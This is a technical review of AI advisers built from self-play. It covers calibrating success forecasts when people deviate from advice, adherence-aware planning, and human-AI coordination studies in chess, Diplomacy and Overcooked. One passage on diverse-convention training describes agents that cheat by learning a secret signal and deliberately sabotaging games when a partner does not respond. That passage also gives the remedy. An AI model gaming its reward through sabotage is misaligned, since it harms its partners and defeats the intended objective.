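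Even with these adjustments, the model was least reliable for the people it had the least data on. For players new to a hero, the calibration slopes were between 0.99 and 1.05 on the games that Segan and colleagues had used while developing the model, but only 0.84 to 0.87 on later games. Because the problem appeared only on fresh games, a developer should keep some users' data out of development altogether.

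Personal scores also go out of date quickly. When Segan and colleagues used week-old player records, the model lost a fifth of the accuracy it had gained from using player records, and with month-old records it lost 40%. Most of the loss over a full year came from players and heroes missing from the old records.

People who follow advice may also make choices they would not have made alone, and the model was too optimistic about such choices. When a player's best hero was banned or already taken, the player did 2.0 points worse than the heroes alone would predict, while the model predicted a shortfall of 1.45 points. These players were not following the model's advice, but advice that steers people away from their habits could cause a similar error.

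### Choose a correction and keep checking it

Showing users a corrected score may change the success rate. If they see 62% instead of 75%, they may trust the adviser less and follow it less often. In the two-move example, if adherence falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the true chance of winning with move A drops from 78% to 72%. The developer therefore has to keep logging outcomes after the correction and repeat the calibration test on them.

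| Correction | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on users' results | Scores and outcomes from similar people who had the advice, with several hundred independent cases per group | The users, their adherence or the scale of the score changes, or cases with the same score differ in ways that the refit ignores |
| Reweight old cases | Old cases with outcomes, and new states without them | Some new states have no old counterpart, a few cases carry most of the weight, or different people make the remaining decisions |
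| Weighted conformal range | The same data as reweighting, and a numerical result to predict | The same conditions fail, the result is only a win or a loss, or good average coverage hides poor coverage in unfamiliar states |
| Personal score | Each user's history, with frequent updates | The user is new, the records are old, or the advice leads people into choices they would not normally make |

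## Choose advice that allows for deviation

A corrected score can show people that the recommended move is a poor one for them, but it doesn't give them a better one. In the two-move example, a person with adherence 0.2 wins 66% of the time after move A and 70% after move B, but the adviser still recommends A. To recommend B, the adviser has to compare the moves based on what this person is likely to do next.

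### The best advice for a given adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet turn this into an optimisation problem. Ordinary planning looks for the policy that would do best if people followed it exactly. They look instead for the advice that gives the best return R once people have mixed it with their own habits:

maximise R( θ π_adv + (1 − θ) π_own ) over all possible π_adv

A developer can solve this with a small change to the usual calculation. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return after action a in state s, with the person following later advice at the same rate. The value of a state is then

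V(s) = θ max Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) Σ π_own(a | s) Q(s, a)

The first term covers the times when the person follows the best available advice, and the second covers the times when they act out of habit. For the reply after move A, the best action is worth 0.90 and the habitual choice is worth 0.60 on average, so the value is 0.60 + 0.30θ, as before.

The adviser picks the action with the highest Q at the current step whatever θ is, so adherence changes the advice only through the later decisions that go into Q. If one choice has no effect on the next situation, as when patients are unrelated and each needs a single decision, the ordinary advice is best for everyone.

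Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove three things about the best advice that make it practical:

- It can be a fixed rule with one action per state, and standard planning methods can find it.
- It never does worse than the person's habits alone, and its return never falls as adherence rises.
- It changes in jumps as θ changes, so a small error in θ often makes no difference. Above some level short of 1, the ordinary advice is already the best.

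Ordinary advice has no such protection. For any adherence between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which it does worse than no advice by as large a margin as one likes. The construction relies on a single bad habit that goes on costing the person for a very long time, so it is a warning and not a forecast. Their calculations for two small textbook problems, with no human participants, give more ordinary figures:

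| Problem | What people do when they don't follow | Largest loss from ignoring adherence | Ordinary advice is best from adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine repair | Never repair | 13.3% | 0.88 |
| Drug dosing | Always give a low dose | 6.5% | 0.82 |
| Drug dosing | Always give a medium dose | 1.0% | 0.51 |
| Drug dosing | Always give a high dose | Almost 0% | 0.20 |

The three dosing rows differ only in the doctors' habits. The ordinary advice is a high dose for the sicker patients, so a doctor who always gives high doses departs from it only for the less sick patients, where a mistake does little harm. A developer therefore needs to know both how often people deviate and what they do instead.

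The developer may know only that adherence lies somewhere in a range. The advice with the best worst case is then the advice that suits the lowest adherence in the range, so the developer needs only a reliable lower limit. But this caution can lower the win rate. If adherence in the two-move example could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the cautious adviser recommends B, which wins 70% of the time. A person whose adherence is 0.6 would have won 78% of the time with A.

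There is some field evidence that adjusting advice to likely deviations helps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where a program recommended a box size for each order. Workers sometimes overruled it, partly because it didn't account for items that fold or compress. Changing the recommendation for orders with more than a 50% chance of being overruled cut deviations by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. But each box was a separate decision, so the study doesn't test the part of the theory about later steps.

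### Learn when to speak and who will follow

Some recommendations aren't worth making. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the adviser withhold a recommendation and penalizes it by β for each one it makes. The paper proves that the best adviser makes a recommendation only where its help from that point on would add at least β to the person's expected return. A developer who can't put a number on β can instead limit the number of recommendations per episode.

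Their model also lets adherence vary with the state and the recommended action, but defines it as the probability that the person takes the recommended action for any reason, including habit. Under this definition, recommending an action can make it less likely, which is impossible in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's formula. If someone would choose an action 80% of the time unprompted but only 70% of the time when advised to, the adviser should give no advice. This definition is also easier to measure, because adherence can be estimated directly as the share of steps with advice where the person takes the recommended action.

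To learn how often people follow its advice, Chen and colleagues' adviser starts by assuming that they always do. It plans the best advice on that assumption, observes an episode, and lowers its estimates of adherence where refusals show they were too high. It keeps the estimates optimistic until it has enough data. This makes untried advice look worthwhile, so the adviser tries it and learns whether people accept it.

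Chen and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated players, in a driving game and a version of Flappy Bird with 140 states. One simulated Flappy Bird player chased stars and another avoided walls. With β at 0.3, the adviser mostly left the star-chaser alone where there were stars and few walls, and the wall-avoider alone where there were walls and few stars.

Assuming full adherence at the start is risky where early mistakes can do serious harm. In the simulations in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026), results suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. In the paper's worked example, which resembles Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's counterexample, recommending the best route helps only if the user accepts more than half of the suggestions. In medicine,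 a developer would do better to start with a low estimate of adherence, even though the adviser would then take longer to learn which demanding recommendations people are willing to follow.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant infers the user's acceptance rate, α, and habits while it works. It starts with a range of possible users and, after each action the user takes, gives more weight to those who were more likely to take that action. It calculates this likelihood with the formula for the effective policy, using α in place of θ.

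Suppose there are two equally likely types of user, who accept 80% and 20% of suggestions, and both choose the suggested action half the time even when they don't accept the suggestion. If a user takes the suggested action, the probability that they are the more compliant type rises from 50% to 60%. If they don't, it falls to 20%. But if both types would choose the action 95% of the time without accepting the suggestion, seeing a user take it raises the probability only to 51%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that when advice and habit always agree, the log can't be used to estimate adherence at all. An adviser can therefore work with someone for months and still not know what they will do at the first serious disagreement.

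In a small grid world with areas that the simulated user strongly avoided, this assistant did as well as one that knew the user's true parameters when acceptance rates were 0.3 or lower. For a user who moved at random, it did no better than ordinary advice. Both results assume that the user's habits stay the same, but advice can change adherence. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients whose willingness to follow daily recommendations falls with burden and fatigue and can rise as they gain confidence.

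### Chess moves for the person who will play on

The best evidence from real people comes from the chess experiment in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. Its adviser recommends the move with the highest expected result if the person plays on. The estimates come from a Leela project network trained further on 256 million positions from human games, with the players' ratings as an input, so the adviser is no longer purely self-trained. For a given rating, the network predicts the next human move and the expected result if two people of that rating finish the game.

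Suppose the adviser can step in only once per game. The benefit of recommending move a is

Δ(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s)

Here Q_H is the expected result if the person plays a and then continues alone, and V_H is the expected result if they also choose this move themselves. The best move to recommend is the one with the highest Q_H, even if an engine rates it lower than another move, and the best time to recommend it is when Δ is largest. This follows from the definitions, so the method's success depends on how well the network predicts people.

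**Simulations.** The researchers tested the method on 500,000 positions from human games, 100,000 at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. After each recommended move, the network played 64 games to the end, imitating players of that rating on both sides. The adviser's move did better than Stockfish's by over 2 percentage points for 800-rated players and by about 0.3 points for 2400-rated players. The differences were all statistically significant, but the same network chose the adviser's moves and simulated the players. If its predictions of human play are wrong, the simulated games can contain the same errors and make the method look better than it is.

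Twenty players recruited through local chess clubs, rated 800 to 2400, then played 600 games in total. Each game started from the position just after a typical human move, Stockfish's move or the adviser's move. The participant played on at a fast time limit against the network, which imitated a player of roughly their strength. Everyone played about ten games after each kind of move.

Below a rating of 2000, players did significantly better after the adviser's move than after either of the others. At the lowest level, its advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 points. Above 2000, players did equally well after the adviser's move and Stockfish's. The network had predicted a gap of at least 20 points at every level.

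We can learn little about ordinary games from these gaps, because the researchers picked positions where they expected large differences. In randomly chosen positions they expected differences of 0.3 to 2.5 points, which could have taken tens of thousands of games to detect. The largest predicted gaps also tend to be overestimates (the winner's curse), which may explain why the advantage vanished for the strongest players. It can't explain why the weakest players gained more than predicted, so the network probably overestimated how well they would handle the positions after Stockfish's moves. With only about 60 to 70 games per kind of move in each of the three rating groups, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of up to 9 points, so a modest advantage for the strongest players could easily have gone unnoticed.

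The trial also imposed the recommendations. The move was already on the board when the game began, so nobody could refuse it. In real use, a single recommendation adds roughly

adherence × Δ(s, a)

and people may accept some moves more readily than others. A move worth 10 points that 20% of players accept adds 2 points on average, while a move worth 6 points that half of them accept adds 3. The trial measured Δ but not adherence, so it can't show which of the two an adviser should recommend.

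### Why frequent advice upsets the human value function

The human value function V_H is calibrated, at best, for a person who makes all the remaining decisions alone. A person does so after a single recommendation, but not if the adviser will step in again. In the two-move example, a person who replies unaided wins 60% of the time after move A, so an adviser using V_H recommends move B, which scores 70%. But if the adviser will supply the right reply after A and the person will play it, A wins 90% of the time, so V_H scores it 30 points too low.

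The researchers saw the effect in simulations of full games, with 2,560 games for each combination of rating, method and frequency of advice. For 800-rated players, the human-aware moves beat Stockfish's even when the adviser chose up to half of the player's moves. For 2400-rated players, they did so only up to about 5%, and Stockfish's moves were better when advice was more frequent. Strong players already continue more like an engine, so they gain less from the human value function, and its errors soon outweigh the benefit.

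In principle, the remedy is to calculate values for the actual mixture of the person's moves and the adviser's, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet do for a fixed θ. This is harder when the adviser decides when to step in, because the values and its later interventions depend on each other. The chess study therefore used V_H as an approximation, which works best when advice is rare.

The adviser should base the score it displays on the same values it uses to choose a move. Otherwise, a player told to play B may see 70% beside it and the self-play figure of 90% beside A, and will reasonably conclude that the advice is wrong.

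### Advice that Diplomacy players could refuse

Players in the Diplomacy study by Gu and colleagues were free to reject the advice. The adviser, PHOLUS, showed players the moves and messages that Cicero would have chosen in their place, and updated these suggestions whenever the player sent a message. The study covered 12 games, 41 players and 1,070 player turns. On each turn, it randomly assigned each player move advice, message advice, both or neither.

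| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

A single value of θ would describe these players badly, since novices accepted move advice five times as often as veterans. Counting matching orders would again overstate adherence, because on average 80% of the orders novices had in mind at the start of a turn already matched PHOLUS's. By the end of the turn, after they had negotiated with other players, agreement had dropped by 10%.

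Gu and colleagues used a regression to estimate how advice affected the number of supply centres (the territories that count as points) a player gained or lost per turn. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centres per turn, or roughly one centre over a three-hour game of ten-minute turns. Move advice had a small positive effect, message advice alone had a negative effect, and the two together had the largest positive effect. Because the advice settings changed from turn to turn, players could apply what they had learned from advice in turns without it, so the study may understate the benefit of having advice throughout.

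In five games played by novices who received both kinds of advice, only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more centres than they started with. Normally three or four of the seven players are eliminated, and complete beginners are usually among the first. Five games are too few to tell how much of this was due to the advice.

Some of the refusals made sense. One player, as Italy, had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. PHOLUS suggested messages to Russia that feigned ignorance. The player ignored the suggestions, asked Turkey for support and kept the city. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice suited Cicero's intentions better than the player's, for example by proposing attacks on someone the player wanted as an ally. A model that treats every deviation as a lapse into habit would adapt to the player's supposed weakness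 when it should adapt to the player's plan. Acceptance may also depend on whether people can judge a proposal, which *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) treats as a separate influence from the proposal's quality.

### Could fitted advice entrench people's weaknesses?

An adviser that steers people away from positions they handle badly also deprives them of practice. For a player with adherence 0 after move A, who finds the right reply half the time, B is the better recommendation today. But if the player found the reply with probability q, A would win with probability 0.30 + 0.60q, which exceeds B's 0.70 when q is above 2/3. Suppose 20 games with A would raise q to 0.9. The player would give up at most two wins during practice, then win 84% of games with A and make up the loss in about 15 games. An adviser that considers only the current game would never recommend A for the sake of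 practice.

There is good evidence that help can make people perform worse once it is removed, although it comes from ordinary chatbots rather than fitted advice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, one group could ask a chatbot for help with 11 fraction problems, and everyone then attempted three more without it. The group that had the chatbot solved 71% of these, and the other group solved 77%. People who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. However, they chose how to use the chatbot, so the kind of help may not have caused this last difference.

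In theory, small initial differences in how much people delegate can grow. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and decays without it, and who delegates more whenever the AI does better. With the paper's standard settings, someone who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI ends up fully skilled if they initially delegate less than a third of the work, but ends up delegating everything if they initially delegate more. A better AI lowers this threshold. The model isn't fitted to data, so the one-third figure shouldn't be taken literally.

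Updating the adviser's model as the person improves, the usual answer to this problem, helps only if the person does improve and the adviser can detect it. The chess network already takes the player's rating as an input, and its advantage over Stockfish's moves shrinks as ratings rise, so an improving player would get more demanding advice. But a player who always receives B gets no practice at the reply after A, and the log contains no new evidence of how likely they are to find it, so even someone who learned the reply from a book would go on getting B.

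The adviser therefore has to lead people into some difficult states on purpose. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a person could learn in a state from the difference between their expected result with help and without it. States that are too easy or too hard score low. The system steers the person towards high-scoring states while still trying to do the task well.

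They tested this with 60 people in driving simulators, using a system that shared control of the car instead of giving advice. In a racing task, people's unaided lap times improved about five times as much after practice with this system as after ordinary shared control. Practising without assistance improved lap times even more, but with over twice as many collisions. In a parking task, the gain from starting angles that people hadn't practised was over seven times as large, but most of the other gains were not statistically clear. Each method had only ten people per task, and the tests came straight after practice.

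That experiment doesn't show that updating works for people either. Srivastava and colleagues used data from earlier drivers to estimate what people could learn, kept those estimates fixed during the hour-long session, and updated them only for simulated learners. A developer can check for entrenchment by occasionally giving users low-stakes episodes without advice and seeing whether their results improve. Losing a few games to this check is acceptable in a chess-training program, but a hospital would need to run it on simulated patients.

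## Retrain the system on the states people create

Advice fitted to the user still relies on values for states that self-play rarely reached. Developers can add these states to training, either by giving the system practice partners that behave more like people or by having it learn from what users do. Most of the evidence comes from cooperative games in which a person and an AI agent each control a player. These games don't involve advice, but the person leads the game into states that two copies of the agent would have avoided.

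### The Overcooked experiments

In the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, two cooks share a small kitchen. They have 400 time steps to put onions in a pot, three per soup, let the soup cook, and deliver it, earning 20 points per bowl. The five kitchen layouts test different kinds of coordination. In one, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another, neither can make a soup alone.

One agent trained in self-play, and another trained in a population of three agents that played each other. A third trained with a model of a human partner, a network trained to copy people's actions from about eight recorded games per layout. This third agent usually started in self-play and gradually switched to the human model. When it played with the model from the start, it tended to leave all the work to the model.

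The test partner was a second human model, trained on different recordings from the first. The self-play agents did far worse with it than with their own copies, while the agent trained with a human model did much better with it than they did. But even an agent trained with the test partner itself scored lower than two self-play agents together, because the partner made mistakes. Retraining can therefore recover only part of the loss. A forecast based on self-play would be too high even for the best possible teammate, so the forecast has to change as well.

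Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one of the three agents. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but only after the researchers removed 41 games, including some in which people got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06). A deployed adviser will also have users who do this, so its developer shouldn't drop them from a calibration test.

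The difference may have been smaller with real people because they adapted, whereas the human model could not learn during a game. Some people noticed, for instance, that a self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, and they kept out of its way.

Carroll and colleagues also used each agent's own policy to predict what the person would do next, and the self-play agents were often confidently wrong. Some gave the person's actual move a probability so close to zero that the researchers had to raise it to 0.1% to calculate a score. The human models never gave the actual move less than about 1%. These are probabilities of actions, not of success, but they show how badly a self-play agent can mispredict a person's actions.

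### A Diplomacy program that only its copies understood

DORA learned to play Diplomacy through self-play, without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, where the zero-sum guarantee applies, but in the full seven-player game it did well with copies of itself and badly with six human-like programs. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, starting from a network that imitated people helped, but self-play still led the program away from human conventions.

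The paper's remedy is to keep a link to human play throughout training. Each player maximises

u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected result, τ is a policy that imitates people, and D measures how far the player's policy π departs from it. Once the search has settled, each action's probability is proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q is the action's expected result. Suppose people choose a move worth 0.5 in 90% of cases and one worth 0.6 in 10%. With λ at 0.1, the better move's share rises to 23%. With λ at 0.01, it is almost 100%.

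The program, Diplodocus, uses a range of λ values to predict the other players' moves and a low one to choose its own. It therefore predicts human-like play from others without copying their mistakes. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. This is strong evidence that the method works with real people, but a system trained this way is no longer self-trained.

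### Varied partners and their earlier versions

Strouse, McKee and colleagues avoided human training data in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained 32 agents separately in self-play, from different random starting points, so that the agents could develop different habits. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, at half its final reward, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to play with all 96 versions, which were kept fixed so that the new agent had to adapt to them.

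Without the earlier versions, the number of soups delivered fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a human model and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners. Also varying the partners' network design did not improve the results further. The researchers then tested the agents with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with the new agent scored higher than teams with a self-play agent or an agent trained on a human model, and people preferred the new agent as a partner.

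One likely reason is that people spent much of the game standing still. A finished self-play agent rarely stands still, so its copies never learn to work around a motionless partner. Untrained and half-trained agents do so often, which gives agents that train with them plenty of practice. An adviser could similarly practise with weak earlier versions of itself to learn what happens after poor moves.

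However, weak partners don't cover everything people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where every self-play partner learns to make onion soup because it is the efficient choice. A person who prefers tomato soup has a sensible plan that none of these partners would follow, and the agent spoils it by interfering. The paper therefore adds partners with different preferences, even ones that lower the reward. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model of possible partners on simulated players first and then on a small amount of human play.

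### Deliberately different conventions

Separate training runs may still arrive at much the same habits. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore reward each new agent for being incompatible with the earlier ones. A convention here is a way of sharing the work, such as both cooks always walking clockwise. The new agent maximises

J(own copy) − α J(earlier agent) + β J(mixed start)

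where J is the expected reward and the earlier agent is the one that the new agent works with best. Leave out the last term and let α be 0.5. A convention that earns 10 with its own copy and 9 with the earlier agent scores 5.5, and one that earns 9 and 2 scores 8. The second is better for training because it adds something new.

An agent trained on only the first two terms can cheat by learning a secret signal, such as putting a plate in an odd place, and sabotaging the game if its partner doesn't respond. The third term prevents this. A mixture of the new and earlier agents plays up to a random step, and then two copies of the new agent take over and earn rewards for playing well from there. The new agent no longer gains from sabotage, because a game that began strangely may still bring rewards. In a simple test game, agents trained without the third term deliberately lost 16% of games with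 the earlier agent, while agents trained with it and a suitable β lost none this way.

Mixed starts give an adviser practice at continuing after someone else's moves. They resemble the random starting positions that removed most of AlphaZero's large value errors in tic-tac-toe. But if the adviser makes all the moves after the start, its value function still learns V_self. For it to learn V_eff, simulated users have to keep deviating until the end of the episode.

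Sarkar and colleagues tested their agents with 25 people in one Overcooked layout. The average score was 3.68 with their method, 2.08 with ordinary self-play and 3.25 with an expert human partner. Twenty players were closest to the convention that ordinary self-play had found, but nobody followed a single convention throughout. Even a user who usually plays like the system can therefore lead it into unfamiliar states.

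### Varied environments

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better with people if a single agent had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) confirmed this with agents that trained only with copies of themselves, but in many different kitchens. The agents could then cooperate with new partners, including people, in kitchens they had never seen.

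Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the environments. They first trained partners in self-play across computer-generated kitchens and kept versions from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with six of these partners, again in varied kitchens. An earlier attempt to combine the two kinds of variety had performed poorly, so they added a second task, predicting the next state of the game, which the agent can only do well if it anticipates its partner's move. Performance dropped when they removed this task.

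In a simpler game, two players had to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, agents trained only on varied environments scored about half as much as those trained with the combined method.

The test with people used two kitchens. Each of 73 participants was randomly assigned to one kitchen and played one short game with each of six agents, in random order. The combined method earned significantly more reward than the other five, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the others had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. The test was narrow because it used only two kitchens, and it did not include ordinary self-play.

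Partner variety alone can't explain the result, because the partners used by Sarkar and colleagues' method differed more from each other on average, by the study's measure, than those used by the combined method.

The combined agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. If the same is true of forecasts of success, an adviser's confidence may be least reliable for the people who most need its help.

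### Copies of unequal strength

KataGo adds variety in another way, by giving one side up to eight times as much search as the other in some of its self-play games. Both sides are given this information. The stronger side learns to seek positions where the weaker one is likely to go wrong, and the weaker side learns to keep the game simple. Because the same network plays both sides, it soon learns to avoid any particular trap, so the habits that remain are more general.

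This could give an adviser some experience of weaker continuations without any human data, but a program with little search doesn't make the same mistakes as a person. David Wu, KataGo's developer, considers the effect on play against weaker humans fairly minor, though Wu has no measurements of it. Wu would use human games to build a program meant to play weaker humans.

### Which remedies avoid human feedback

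| Remedy | Human input to training | People in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Partner model learned from people | Recorded games | 60 |
| Penalty for departing from human play | Recorded games | 62 |
| Varied partners and their earlier versions | None | 114 |
| Deliberately different conventions | None | 25 |
| Varied environments | None | 73, in the combined study |
| Varied partners and environments | None | 73 |
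| Copies of unequal strength | None | No measurements |

"None" refers only to the training. Strouse and colleagues used a model built from human games to help choose which agents to test with people, so human data still influenced the result. Zhang and colleagues built a similar model but used it only for evaluation. A developer who advertises a system as free of human feedback should say how human data affected the choice between versions.

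The results suggest that self-play can produce good partners for people without human data, at least in a small game with a clear reward. None of the studies tested systems that give advice. To adapt the methods to advice, a developer could simulate users who follow each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise choose a move from a weaker version of the program. The developer would then train the value function on results that include those users' mistakes.

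### Better performance without better confidence

These studies measured rewards and people's opinions, not whether the agents' forecasts of success were calibrated. Rewards can improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose an adviser's average confidence score is 75%, but its users succeed 60% of the time. After retraining, they succeed 68% of the time, but the average score rises to 85%. The users do better, but the adviser's overconfidence grows from 15 percentage points to 17.

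As with AlphaZero, an agent can play well with inaccurate values. Most of the Overcooked agents use the value function only during training, not to choose moves afterward, so an error in it may never show up in the reward.

When a system trains with varied partners, its value function also learns an average over them. Suppose half the simulated users win 80% of games from some state and the other half win 50%. If the adviser can't tell them apart, the best single score is 65%, which is calibrated in training but 15 points wrong for every user. The mix of simulated users, chosen to make the agent adaptable, also may not match the mix of real ones. If three quarters of real users are of the weaker kind, the true average is 57.5%.

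After each retraining, the developer has to repeat the calibration test on new episodes in which people use the new adviser, again grouping the states by the number of deviations. The old log isn't enough, because its outcomes depended on the old advice, and a step recorded as a deviation may match what the new adviser recommends. But the old log does contain states that people really reached. Before any user sees the new scores, the developer can replay these states with the new system to check whether retraining has reduced the estimation error.

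### Learn from deviations after deployment

Once people use the adviser, their deviations supply the states that self-play missed. *Altruistic Ride Sharing* (Singh, Mehra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that recommends which passengers a driver should pick up. The driver may choose someone else or nobody. The system stores the state, the driver's actual choice, the reward and the next state, and later trains on these records.

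It replays the most surprising records most often. The surprise is the difference between the value it predicted and a target calculated from what happened next:

δ = Q(s, a) − [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

A record's chance of selection is proportional to |δ|^0.6, where δ is the error, so an error ten times as large makes selection about four times as likely. Singh and colleagues expect most of the surprising records to come from cases where people depart from the system's advice.

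This is still only a proposal. Singh and colleagues tested the ride-sharing system in simulations based on New York taxi trips, with 100 to 200 simulated commuters, and no driver overruled its advice. The design would also correct only part of the error in the score. Training on deviations can reduce the estimation error in the states they lead to, but the continuation mismatch would remain. The next action, a′, comes from the system's own policy, so the target is calculated as if the driver will follow all later advice. Removing the mismatch would require replacing Q(s′, a′) in the target with the value that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculate from the mixture of advice and habit. In the two-move example, this would lower the target for move A from 0.90 to 0.78 at adherence 0.6.

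Replaying surprising records can also distort a confidence score. If a state is won 80% of the time and scored at 80%, a loss is a bigger surprise than a win, so training sees losses too often. With an exponent of 0.6 and a squared-error loss, the score would settle where

0.8 (1 − v)^1.6 = 0.2 v^1.6

which gives v ≈ 0.70. The score would be 10 points too low even with unlimited data. The usual remedy is to give frequently replayed records less weight. Singh and colleagues' design does this, with a correction that is partial at first and complete by the end of training. A developer who leaves the correction incomplete because the advice already seems good may end up with a poorly calibrated score.

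In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested learning during deployment on a real two-armed robot. The robot had first learned from human demonstrations, so it was not self-trained. An operator watched it work and took over when necessary. The system recorded whether the operator or the robot had chosen each action, trained on both kinds, and updated the robot's policy after every five successful episodes. Training for each task took less than an hour.

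They then ran the robot 20 times without help on each of four tasks, such as folding a towel. It made more progress than before and more than a robot trained on an equal amount of new demonstrations. A robot that kept its original policy while the data were collected and was trained afterwards did about as well as the one updated during the session.

Training seemed to work better when it took into account whether the operator or the robot had chosen each action. In a task where the robot inserted a screwdriver bit, the operator controlled only 3.7% of the recorded steps. The robot completed an average of 80% of the task's stages when training used this information, compared with 65% when training ignored it and 67.5% when training used only the operator's actions from the session. This comparison covers one task, with 20 runs per version.

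The robot study did not measure confidence scores, and its data would be unsuitable for training one. The system kept only successful episodes, so a score trained on them would always predict success. Some of those episodes also succeeded only because the operator rescued the robot. A log used to train an adviser's confidence score has to include failures and record who made each decision.

Takeovers are corrections, so a system that learns from them no longer learns without human feedback. A system that learns only from the results of users' deviations is closer to the diagnostic programs that learn from old patient files. Such a system doesn't assume the person's choice was right, which is sensible because many deviations are mistakes, but people still determine which states it learns about.

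### A new adviser changes its users

Retraining fits the adviser to how people responded to the previous version. People may follow the new advice more often if it is better. If it is unfamiliar, they may follow it less often or depart from it at different points. Carroll and colleagues saw players adjust to an agent within a single game. They suggested collecting new human data with each version of the agent and updating the human model.

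The two-move example shows when this process settles. Move A wins with probability 0.60 + 0.30θ. Suppose adherence θ is 0.60 when the displayed score is 78%, and changes by k percentage points for each point the score changes. A score of 78% is then correct. If the score starts at another value and the developer repeatedly replaces it with the users' latest success rate, each round multiplies its distance from 78% by 0.30k.

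| Displayed score (k = 1) | Adherence | True chance of winning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0% | 0.72 | 81.6% | 8.4 points |
| 81.6% | 0.64 | 79.1% | 2.5 points |
| 79.1% | 0.61 | 78.3% | 0.8 points |

If k is 4, the distance grows by a fifth each round until adherence reaches 0 or 1. Everyone would then follow the advice if the system displayed 90%, and no one would if it displayed 60%, and either score would become correct. A calibrated score may therefore be only one of several that users' reactions could make correct, and not necessarily the one with the best results.

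A developer can observe these reactions by giving the new version to a random half of users and comparing adherence, success rates and calibration between the two halves. The developer should keep the old deviations in the training data even if people now deviate less. Otherwise the states after a deviation will become rare in the data again, and the next version may be no better prepared for them than the original self-play system. The robot study by Gu and colleagues does not rule out this problem, because they did not test whether their robots kept their skills over the longer term.
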